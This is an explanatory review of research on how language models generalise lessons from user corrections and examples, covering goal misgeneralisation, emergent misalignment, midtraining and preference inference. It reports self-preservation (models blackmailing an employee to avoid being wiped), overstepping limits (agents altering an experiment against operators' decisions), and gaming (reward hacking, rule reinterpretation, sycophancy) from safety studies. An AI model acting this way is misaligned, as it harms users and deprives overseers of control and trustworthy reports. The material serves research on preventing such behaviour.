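Results from the online shop also suggest a limit on how long such learning stays useful. The four models that did well under the strict judge had dropped to between 9 and 22 points by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They received only about two lessons a day, because clear approval was rare, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline. Models that judged their own work after hearing the user's reaction did worse. Their average peaked at 52 in the first week,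 had returned to its starting level by day 14, and was 5 after a year. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a different method, which rescores each token instead of accepting or rejecting a whole attempt. But their training on real conversations made only two passes through a fixed set of logs, so a similar decline over months of use is still possible.

Kongsilp mainly advises trusting a user's verdict only where she could check the result, and adding outcomes that software can verify. He also suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. If Ruth's assistant emails Tom at an old address and tells her only that it has emailed him, she will thank it. Her second attempt to reach him a week later would be better evidence of how well the assistant did than her thanks.

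Rapid training is poorly suited to evidence that arrives late, though. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which keeps the data close to on-policy. With a new version every five hours, a bug found after three weeks would be feedback on a model about a hundred versions old.

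## Do lessons taught by example carry over to new situations?

Ruth might correct her AI assistant's emails to Tom for months and then ask it to turn down a job applicant. Whether her corrections help with the new task depends on the rule the model learned from them, and several rules often fit the same examples.

### Ten short notes to a manager

Suppose Ruth trains her assistant on ten emails, all short notes to her manager. These emails fit both "be brief" and "be brief with superiors". This is underspecification, and more short notes to her manager wouldn't help, because they would fit both rules too.

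Supervised fine-tuning can't choose between the rules, because its loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the emails in the training data. Bayes' theorem shows what would settle the matter for an ideal learner that weighs two rules, A and B, against the evidence:

P(A | emails) / P(B | emails) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(emails | A) / P(emails | B)].

Let A be "be brief" and B be "be brief with superiors". If both rules make the ten notes equally probable, the last fraction is 1, and the learner still favours whichever rule it favoured at the start. More such notes wouldn't change that. Suppose Ruth then adds a long email to a trainee. If an email of that length has a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.4 under B, this one email shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 20.

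A language model's original training makes some rules easier for it to learn than others, so it can settle on a rule that nobody intended even when every example is sound. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear, and it learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable on its own, and the team noticed the pattern only when they looked at the dataset as a whole. They then built software to search their data for such patterns before training.

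In reinforcement learning, a related failure is called goal misgeneralisation, where a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned exactly the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping competently over the obstacles. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

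CoinRun's reward was correct throughout, but the training levels never separated the two goals. This differs from reward hacking such as Composer's, where invalid tool calls earned a better score than the developers intended.

### New cases and new kinds of case

If Ruth's assistant has learned to chase Tom, an email to another late supplier is a similar task, while a letter to a bereaved colleague is a different kind of task. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that both the distance and the direction of a new case from the training data matter, although researchers often label anything unlike that data "out of distribution". Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks from pictures of forks with three and five tines. A familiar fork seen from a new angle is an easy test. A fork with four tines lies between the training examples, and one with six lies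 just beyond them. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, differs in several ways at once, and the network will probably get it wrong.

The essay recommends broadening the data in two ways. Ruth could vary what matters to the decision, such as the recipient and the purpose of the email. She could also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as names and dates, so that the model doesn't associate the lesson with them. The advice is sensible, but the essay proposes it for aligning powerful AI systems and has no experiment to support it.

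In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained language models to match the spread of people's answers to survey questions. The models also matched people better on new questions from the same domain. Transfer to other topics depended on how the topics were related, as with politics and trust in institutions. The people who supplied the data were answering surveys, not teaching a model how to behave.

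AI companies and research groups ran most of the experiments on new kinds of case, using examples that developers designed and AI models wrote. None of these examples came from ordinary users, so applying the results to someone like Ruth is an inference.

### Teaching Claude why

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of simulations that use fictional settings to test for agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that an AI agent takes to protect itself or its goals. In one, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the agent and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's own Claude, threatened to expose the affair.

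Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been chats without tool use, so running a company's inbox was a new kind of case. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. As evidence, they cite a sabotage scenario in which the model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

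The team first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training the model on scenarios much like those in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. Claude Sonnet 4 responded to them, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to misbehave. After this training, the model still misbehaved in 15% of runs, down from 22%, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

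The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt and removed the instructions before training. These responses also avoided misconduct but discussed the model's ethics and values more actively. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. The model's private reasoning was switched off, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in its answer.

In the third kind of training data, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These dialogues looked nothing like the tests. In one dialogue, a security engineer at an electricity company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the decision belongs with the people who run the grid, and suggests faster ways for them to approve action.

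| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice dialogues did as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. This result depended partly on how the answers were written, not just on the dialogues' subject. In the last step of making the dialogues, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 19%. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the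 users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, which could be due to chance.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why good conduct makes sense. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the researchers generated new responses instead of adding reasons to the old ones. The most effective instructions told the model to oppose deception, act openly and leave final decisions to humans, so the resulting examples may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations.

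### Good scores near the test

Training on scenarios like the tests improved scores on those tests but didn't reduce misconduct in an automated audit that covers a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice dialogues had the best overall result in an older version of that audit, although its training data was by far the smallest.

Underspecification is a likely explanation. Thousands of transcripts in which an AI turns down an obvious temptation fit the rule "be honest and accept human oversight", but they also fit "don't take the bait in stories like this one". A test built from similar stories can't distinguish these rules, just as another note to Ruth's manager couldn't show whether her assistant is brief with everyone. The narrow rule doesn't fit the dialogues in which an adviser talks to a grid engineer, because they contain no bait to refuse. Kutasov and colleagues didn't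 directly test which rule each model had learned, but they warn that training on examples similar to the test makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Two of the company's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on scenarios like the tests. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

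Later models also fail in some new situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI research agent whose team went ahead with an experiment despite the agent's objections. Newer Claude models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, though they told the team what they had done. A model with a near-zero blackmail rate can therefore still override its operators' decisions in other situations. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so the results don't measure how common such behaviour would be in ordinary use.

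### Stating the rule

A much simpler experiment shows that adding one sentence can change how well a lesson carries over. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on worked mathematics problems with a box around each final answer. They wanted it to box its answers to all questions, including requests for gift ideas. With examples alone, it did so for 10.3% of questions outside mathematics. When each training answer also included a sentence stating that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%.

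The added sentence states how widely the rule applies, without giving a reason for using boxes. It therefore rules out the narrower rule "use a box in mathematics", which the examples alone had left open. Part of the effect is probably that the model writes the sentence first and then follows it. But the lesson also transferred well when the sentence appeared at various points in the training answers.

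A control experiment complicates this account. A sentence that never mentions boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised the figure to 62.5%. Other irrelevant sentences gave figures between 21.5% and 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Adding text to a set of examples can therefore improve transfer even when the text explains nothing relevant. A similar control would make the Claude results easier to interpret.

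In another experiment, researchers trained a model to take animal suffering into account when giving everyday advice. One set of training answers gave explicit reasons about animals, and another made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. Training on the explicit reasons led the model to express more concern for animals on new prompts, and it still answered coding questions normally. However, the answers were scored on how much concern they expressed, so the model could raise its score partly by repeating the kind of reasons it had learned.

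Ruth could state the scope of her own rule in a few words, such as "I keep emails short for everyone". In InterPReT, typed instructions helped novices' driving policies on unfamiliar tracks. This is some evidence that stating a rule's scope can work for ordinary teachers, though a new track is still the same kind of case.

### Explaining the principles first

Developers can also explain the intended rule before the model sees any examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage of training between pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, and fine-tuning. The model spec is a document that describes how the model should behave. The procedure has three steps:

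1. An AI model writes many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
2. The model trains on these documents as it would on any other text.
3. Supervised fine-tuning then shows it conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

An experiment on cheese preferences shows how the documents affect what the model learns from the conversations. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, American things, or simply those cheeses. One copy was first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and it later favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other was first trained on documents that explained them by American values, and it later endorsed more pro-American views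 on politics and culture. In the formula for Ruth's emails, the documents changed P(A) / P(B), the learner's starting odds, while the examples stayed the same.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, but in the tests the model managed a company's email. Emails there showed that the model might be replaced, and it could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

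| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned behaviour | Qwen3-32B, misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither stage came close to these results on its own. Midtraining also cut the number of demonstrations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. This reduction doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents used in midtraining. With enough examples that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone did about as well on Qwen3, though by then both methods scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

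The tests differed in form from the examples, which contained no agents or tools, but their subject was more familiar because the spec was about exactly the motives the tests try to provoke. The result is therefore good evidence that a lesson can carry over from conversation to action, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to a problem the spec's writers hadn't thought of.

### Do reasons work better than more rules?

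Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour and "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

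*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), a later study, found no such advantage. The researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution. One version gave no reason for its rules, one said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one justified them by America's interests. The three models behaved much alike. The researchers then rewarded them for breaking the rules, for instance by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. All three learned to do so, usually arguing that their rules didn't cover the request. The earlier training still had some effect on tasks unlike the rewarded ones.

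The two results may not conflict. America's standing is a strange reason for refusing to help someone make a weapon, and a poor explanation of a rule may not help a model apply it. Each constitution also had only one training run, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But the study shows that later rewards that conflict with a lesson can override it, even when the lesson transfers well. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

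Even harmless training can weaken a lesson. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3 models and trained them further on general examples unrelated to the spec. At the worst point, the model that had previously received only fine-tuning lost 88% of its improvement on the misalignment tests, while the model that had also received midtraining lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes are uncertain, but the gap is large.

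### Where the effect of midtraining faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less success. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems face a choice and behave well. The documents included invented news articles, lectures and film plots. It trained a second copy on documents in which the AI systems behave badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

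On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the copies ranked as expected, with the one that had read about good conduct doing best. On most of the chat tests, it scored about the same as the copy that had read about bad conduct, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about bad conduct gave better answers than the one that had read about good conduct. On tests of agents at work, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI misconduct more salient to the model, whether the AI systems in them behaved well or badly.

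| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of one spec and its reasons | Fictional AI systems choosing well or badly |
| Next stage | Conversations that demonstrate the spec | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Agent tests | Large reduction in misaligned behaviour | No significant difference on average |

Li and colleagues tested whether documents improve what a model learns from later demonstrations of the same principles, whereas OpenAI left out such demonstrations so that safety training couldn't hide or strengthen the documents' effect. OpenAI's result is closer to Li and colleagues' finding that midtraining alone does far less than midtraining followed by demonstrations. OpenAI's model also went through extensive reasoning training after the documents, and de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment suggests that even unrelated training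 can weaken what a model has learned this way.

It is harder to say which of these differences mattered most. A lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's documents also described why the AI avoided the alternative. The use of fiction can't be the whole explanation either, because Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, followed by generic chats, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the training rewarded harmless behaviour, which is a less demanding test than long training on mathematics and coding.

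A Google DeepMind team tested Gemini in four situations unlike the single-turn advice in its training data: a client with delusions who seeks agreement from an AI therapist, work under pressure to break rules, a threat to the agent's autonomy, and an automated auditor trying to provoke misconduct over five turns. Demonstrations in chat form improved the results on all four, and midtraining improved most of them, though the team spent weeks getting midtraining to work at all. Early versions of the model could list their intended principles before they reliably acted on them, so quizzing a model about its values is a poor way to tell whether it has learned them.

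### Learning to use corrections

A model might also learn to make good use of whatever correction it receives, a skill that applies to any subject. Current models often do this badly. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user reads a long answer and types "be concise". One commercial model rewrites the answer in a few lines, while another replies that it will be concise from now on but leaves the answer as it is.

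Klissarov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash practise on mathematics problems, with software checking each answer. If an answer was wrong, an automated teacher that had seen the solution gave a hint without revealing it, and the model tried again. The model received a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within a set number of turns and 0 if it didn't. Access to the solution was enough to make the teacher's hints useful, so the teacher didn't have to be a better model.

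The table compares the original model, a model trained on mathematics by ordinary reinforcement learning without hints, and a model that had practised with the teacher. A teacher also gave hints during the first three tests. In the other tests, the models received responses only from the game or task.

| Task | Original | Ordinary training | Practice with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, visual puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
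| Codeforces, programming | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini, language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Only Connect Wall, word grouping | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Aider, code editing | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Practice with hints carried over to subjects the model hadn't practised, but ordinary training on mathematics mostly didn't. The average gain across all ten tasks without a teacher was nearly five points. Word grouping and mazes improved a lot, but several games hardly changed and code editing got worse. In the conversations that Klissarov and colleagues examined, the original model tended to repeat its wrong answer after a hint, while the trained one reconsidered it.

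The ability to use a correction within a conversation transferred, but Klissarov and colleagues leave turning such lessons into lasting knowledge to future work. Ruth might need to tell such a model only once that an email is too long, but she would have to tell it again the next day, as with any lesson kept only in the prompt.

Ruth also differs from the automated teacher in that she may misremember what Tom promised. The teacher had the correct solution, so following its hints was nearly always right. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether training a model to be this responsive could also make it sycophantic, but they haven't tested it.

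## Can a few examples change more than the user meant?

An assistant can also apply a lesson too broadly. Suppose Ruth wants her assistant to bargain harder, and gives it some old emails in which she bluffed suppliers about rival offers. Those emails also fit the rule "lie when it helps", and an assistant that learned this rule might mislead Ruth too. Nobody seems to have tested this with a user like Ruth, but researchers have trained models on one narrow kind of bad answer and found that the models also behaved differently on subjects the examples didn't cover.

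### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The fine-tuned model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice when asked about things unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

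Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since nobody picked those questions after seeing the results. Another AI model judged the answers, counting only coherent ones as misaligned.

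Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the effect. It depended on what giving that code implied about the assistant.

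But the innocent purpose didn't remove the effect entirely. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that control with GPT-4.1, and the model answered ordinary questions almost perfectly. When they put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

The effect isn't limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes versions of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did nothing like this. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, did slightly more damage than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had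 safety training, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain it.

### A character the model already knows

The leading explanation is that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers must make those answers more likely, and one way to do that is to shift the model towards a malicious speaker, who would also recommend robbing a bank. This is another case of underspecification, because the examples fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, and the broad one happens to be easy to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data better. The explanation also fits the classroom control, since a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher.

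Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that each respond to particular kinds of text. One feature that became more active after the harmful training responded most to speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

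In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they selected had any such effect, but features picked at random almost never did.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the internal activity of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, when prompts described the speaker as reckless and when they described the speaker as cautious. This comparison gave him a set of directions in the model's activity. Blocking them throughout the harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the experiment can't show that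 these directions affect only the spread of bad behaviour beyond the training examples. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of an innocent purpose. In his training runs on code, the classroom version led to at least as many misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) as the plain version (1.8–5.2%).

### Closeness to the training examples

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the main challenge to this explanation. The researchers measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

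The form of the examples mattered too. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. In another test, Li, Dai and colleagues took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and suppressed it in a model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, when they should have fallen if both models had taken on the same evil character.

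The correlation is less precise than it looks, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the internal layer where it was strongest. It is still good evidence that the model doesn't switch entirely to an evil character. But the pattern would be much the same if an evil character appeared mainly in situations resembling the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues' classroom result suggests that something like this happens.

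A finding by Vetter and colleagues may matter more for interactive training. Fine-tuning models on human-written web pages that strongly activated the villainous features didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that an AI model had written from the same pages did. The two datasets differed in both authorship and format, so either difference could explain the result. Still, Vetter and colleagues point out that every dataset known to cause this misalignment came from a language model, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to examples that users write themselves.

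### Predicting the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the spread can be predicted. They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on answers that showed one of two traits: unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or extreme sycophancy about law or medicine. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, then measured how often each trait appeared in the taught subject and in others, such as cooking or do-it-yourself.

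Let p be the share of answers with the trait in the taught subject and q the share in another subject. They fitted

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 31% of the time. If the first figure rose to 84%, the second would rise to about 54%.

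In the main analysis, one line fitted the five models well for each of the 14 pairs of subjects, with an R² of at least 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). In a harder test, where the line was fitted on four models and used to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo barely carried unsafe sports advice over to medicine, though the other models did. Sycophancy spread almost completely, so a model that had learned to flatter people about law flattered them about as often on other subjects.

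Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, mostly reduced the spread by making the model learn less of what the examples taught. Updating only the last three layers of the network reduced the spread for a given amount of learning in the case of unsafe advice, but not sycophancy.

The method can warn of a side effect only if someone has already measured both subjects in other models. All the subjects tested here also involved giving advice.

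### Questions about pictures

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that takes pictures and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it general questions about unrelated pictures. Its score rose from about 1 to 71 on a scale where 100 is the most harmful. On questions without pictures, the score reached only 41.

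When fine-tuning could adjust fewer of the model's parameters, the scores were 39 with pictures and 1 without, so a text-only safety test would have missed the problem. The scores count only the worst of three answers to each question, so they overstate the problem a typical user would encounter. The paper's title mentions agents, but the model only answered questions.

Even when only 10% of the training data was harmful, the score with pictures was 39. Gulati and Raval give the same figure and margin of error for the restricted version, so one of the two may be a mistake. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment became visible when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it became visible only at three-quarters. There doesn't seem to be a generally safe share of bad examples.

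### Harmless examples and lost refusals

Even ordinary, harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues and He and colleagues with showing this in 2024. The finding worried companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer could weaken the safety training without meaning to.

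The newer study examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even in models that now refused less often. These models apparently still detected the harm but acted on it less often. Only some datasets weakened refusals. Earlier work had linked weaker refusals to examples that resemble harmful ones, to unusual examples, and to general instruction-following data rather than task-specific data.

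But training on task data isn't always safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training two models on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful data did. A method that protects the internal structure behind refusals preserved much more of the safety behaviour, and the models still performed competitively on the mathematics.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weaker refusals and emergent misalignment as separate failures. A model with weaker refusals complies with a harmful request it would once have declined, while an emergently misaligned model may suggest a crime to someone who only said they were bored. Ruth's polite emails could plausibly weaken a model's refusals without causing emergent misalignment, and she would never find out by asking for more emails.

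### Testing beyond the taught task

If Ruth checks only whether her assistant now bargains harder, she won't find out whether it has also started to mislead her. People who teach a model by example also need to test it on unrelated subjects and on requests it should refuse. The examples may also change the model's outlook. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes cases where developers deliberately taught a model one narrow stance and it picked up a broader ideology.

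Unrelated questions can still fail to reveal the fault if they look nothing like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. Ruth should therefore also ask her unrelated questions in the style of a supplier email.

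### Safeguards and their costs

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways of preventing the effect during training:

- **A penalty on movement.** The training loss includes the distance from the starting model, as in reinforcement learning on preferences.
- **A persona vector.** Software adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. The weights then have less reason to shift that way themselves.
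- **An inoculation prompt.** The training prompt tells the model to be evil, which accounts for the bad answers. Later users don't get this prompt.
- **General data.** The developers mix in 5% of ordinary helpful conversations, either at random or by choosing those that misaligned models find much less likely than an aligned model does.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security answers. The first two columns below average the results over these four datasets. The second shows whether the model could still learn what its examples taught. A high figure there is good for a provider that wants fine-tuning to work, even though these examples taught something bad. The last column comes from a harmless task in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings.

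| Safeguard | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, taught subject | Correct answers, swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| Penalty on movement | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| General data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| General data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

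The penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all, because the task required it to behave very differently from before. It did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In a separate test of reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy fell from 66% to 38% with the persona vector, but rose to 91% without it. Selected general data had the best overall results. To choose this data, a provider first has to train some misaligned models and use them to score the candidates, but the provider can reuse the scores. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

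A low rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions may also mean that the fault is hidden. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was prompted to answer in the format of a code template. Inoculation has a similar weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers under a prompt that requested them. When the same prompt was used with unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned. Training the model on wrong answers it had written itself, which is close to on-policy data, reduced the rate to 11.6%.

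Attempts to repair a model afterwards have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment from insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments was largely an artefact of answer length. Gulati and Raval's model still scored 41 after training on about 2,000 harmless examples, and 50 when they instead steered its internal activity away from the harmful direction.

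Ruth has a simpler option if her lesson is stored in a removable add-on, as with DITTO. The software can then turn on the add-on only for supplier emails. This limits where a side effect can appear, but someone would still need to check those emails for lies she never asked for.

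## Can people show a model what they want?

Ruth's old emails to suppliers contain bluffs about rival offers. She may think a good price is worth a lie, or she may dislike lying but have been in a hurry and unable to think of an honest argument. An assistant that copied her emails would bluff in both cases, but she would want that only in the first. Her emails are a product of both her aims and her mistakes, so a learner has to separate the two to work out whether she wants it to bluff.

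### One action, opposite aims

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much she values it. The planner represents everything that turns those values into behaviour, including her biases and errors, so her policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

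In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

| What Alice wants | How she judges Bob's hand | What she expects | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | By the odds | To win | Calls |
| To flatter Bob by letting him win a lot | By his confidence | To lose | Calls |

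An observer could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, much as Ruth's long email to a trainee helped to separate two rules about length. But some explanations survive any amount of watching. Let −p be a planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Ruth would send the same emails whether she wanted her delivery and acted sensibly to get it, wanted it never to arrive but always chose the worst way to stop it, or wanted nothing and typed out of habit.

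Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two, though most people would reject them as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. The habit explanation is close to the shortest possible, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains little else. A true account would also have to record which of her actions were errors, so it is probably longer. Their argument that it is longer is informal, and rests partly on how much people disagree about what counts as rational.

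Their result applies to a learner that favours simple explanations but assumes nothing else about how people go wrong. People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so they must share some further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will resolve the remaining ambiguity. Reward models already use a formula that turns a one-point lead into a 73% chance of being preferred. It assumes that people usually choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random, which rules out the perverse Ruth.

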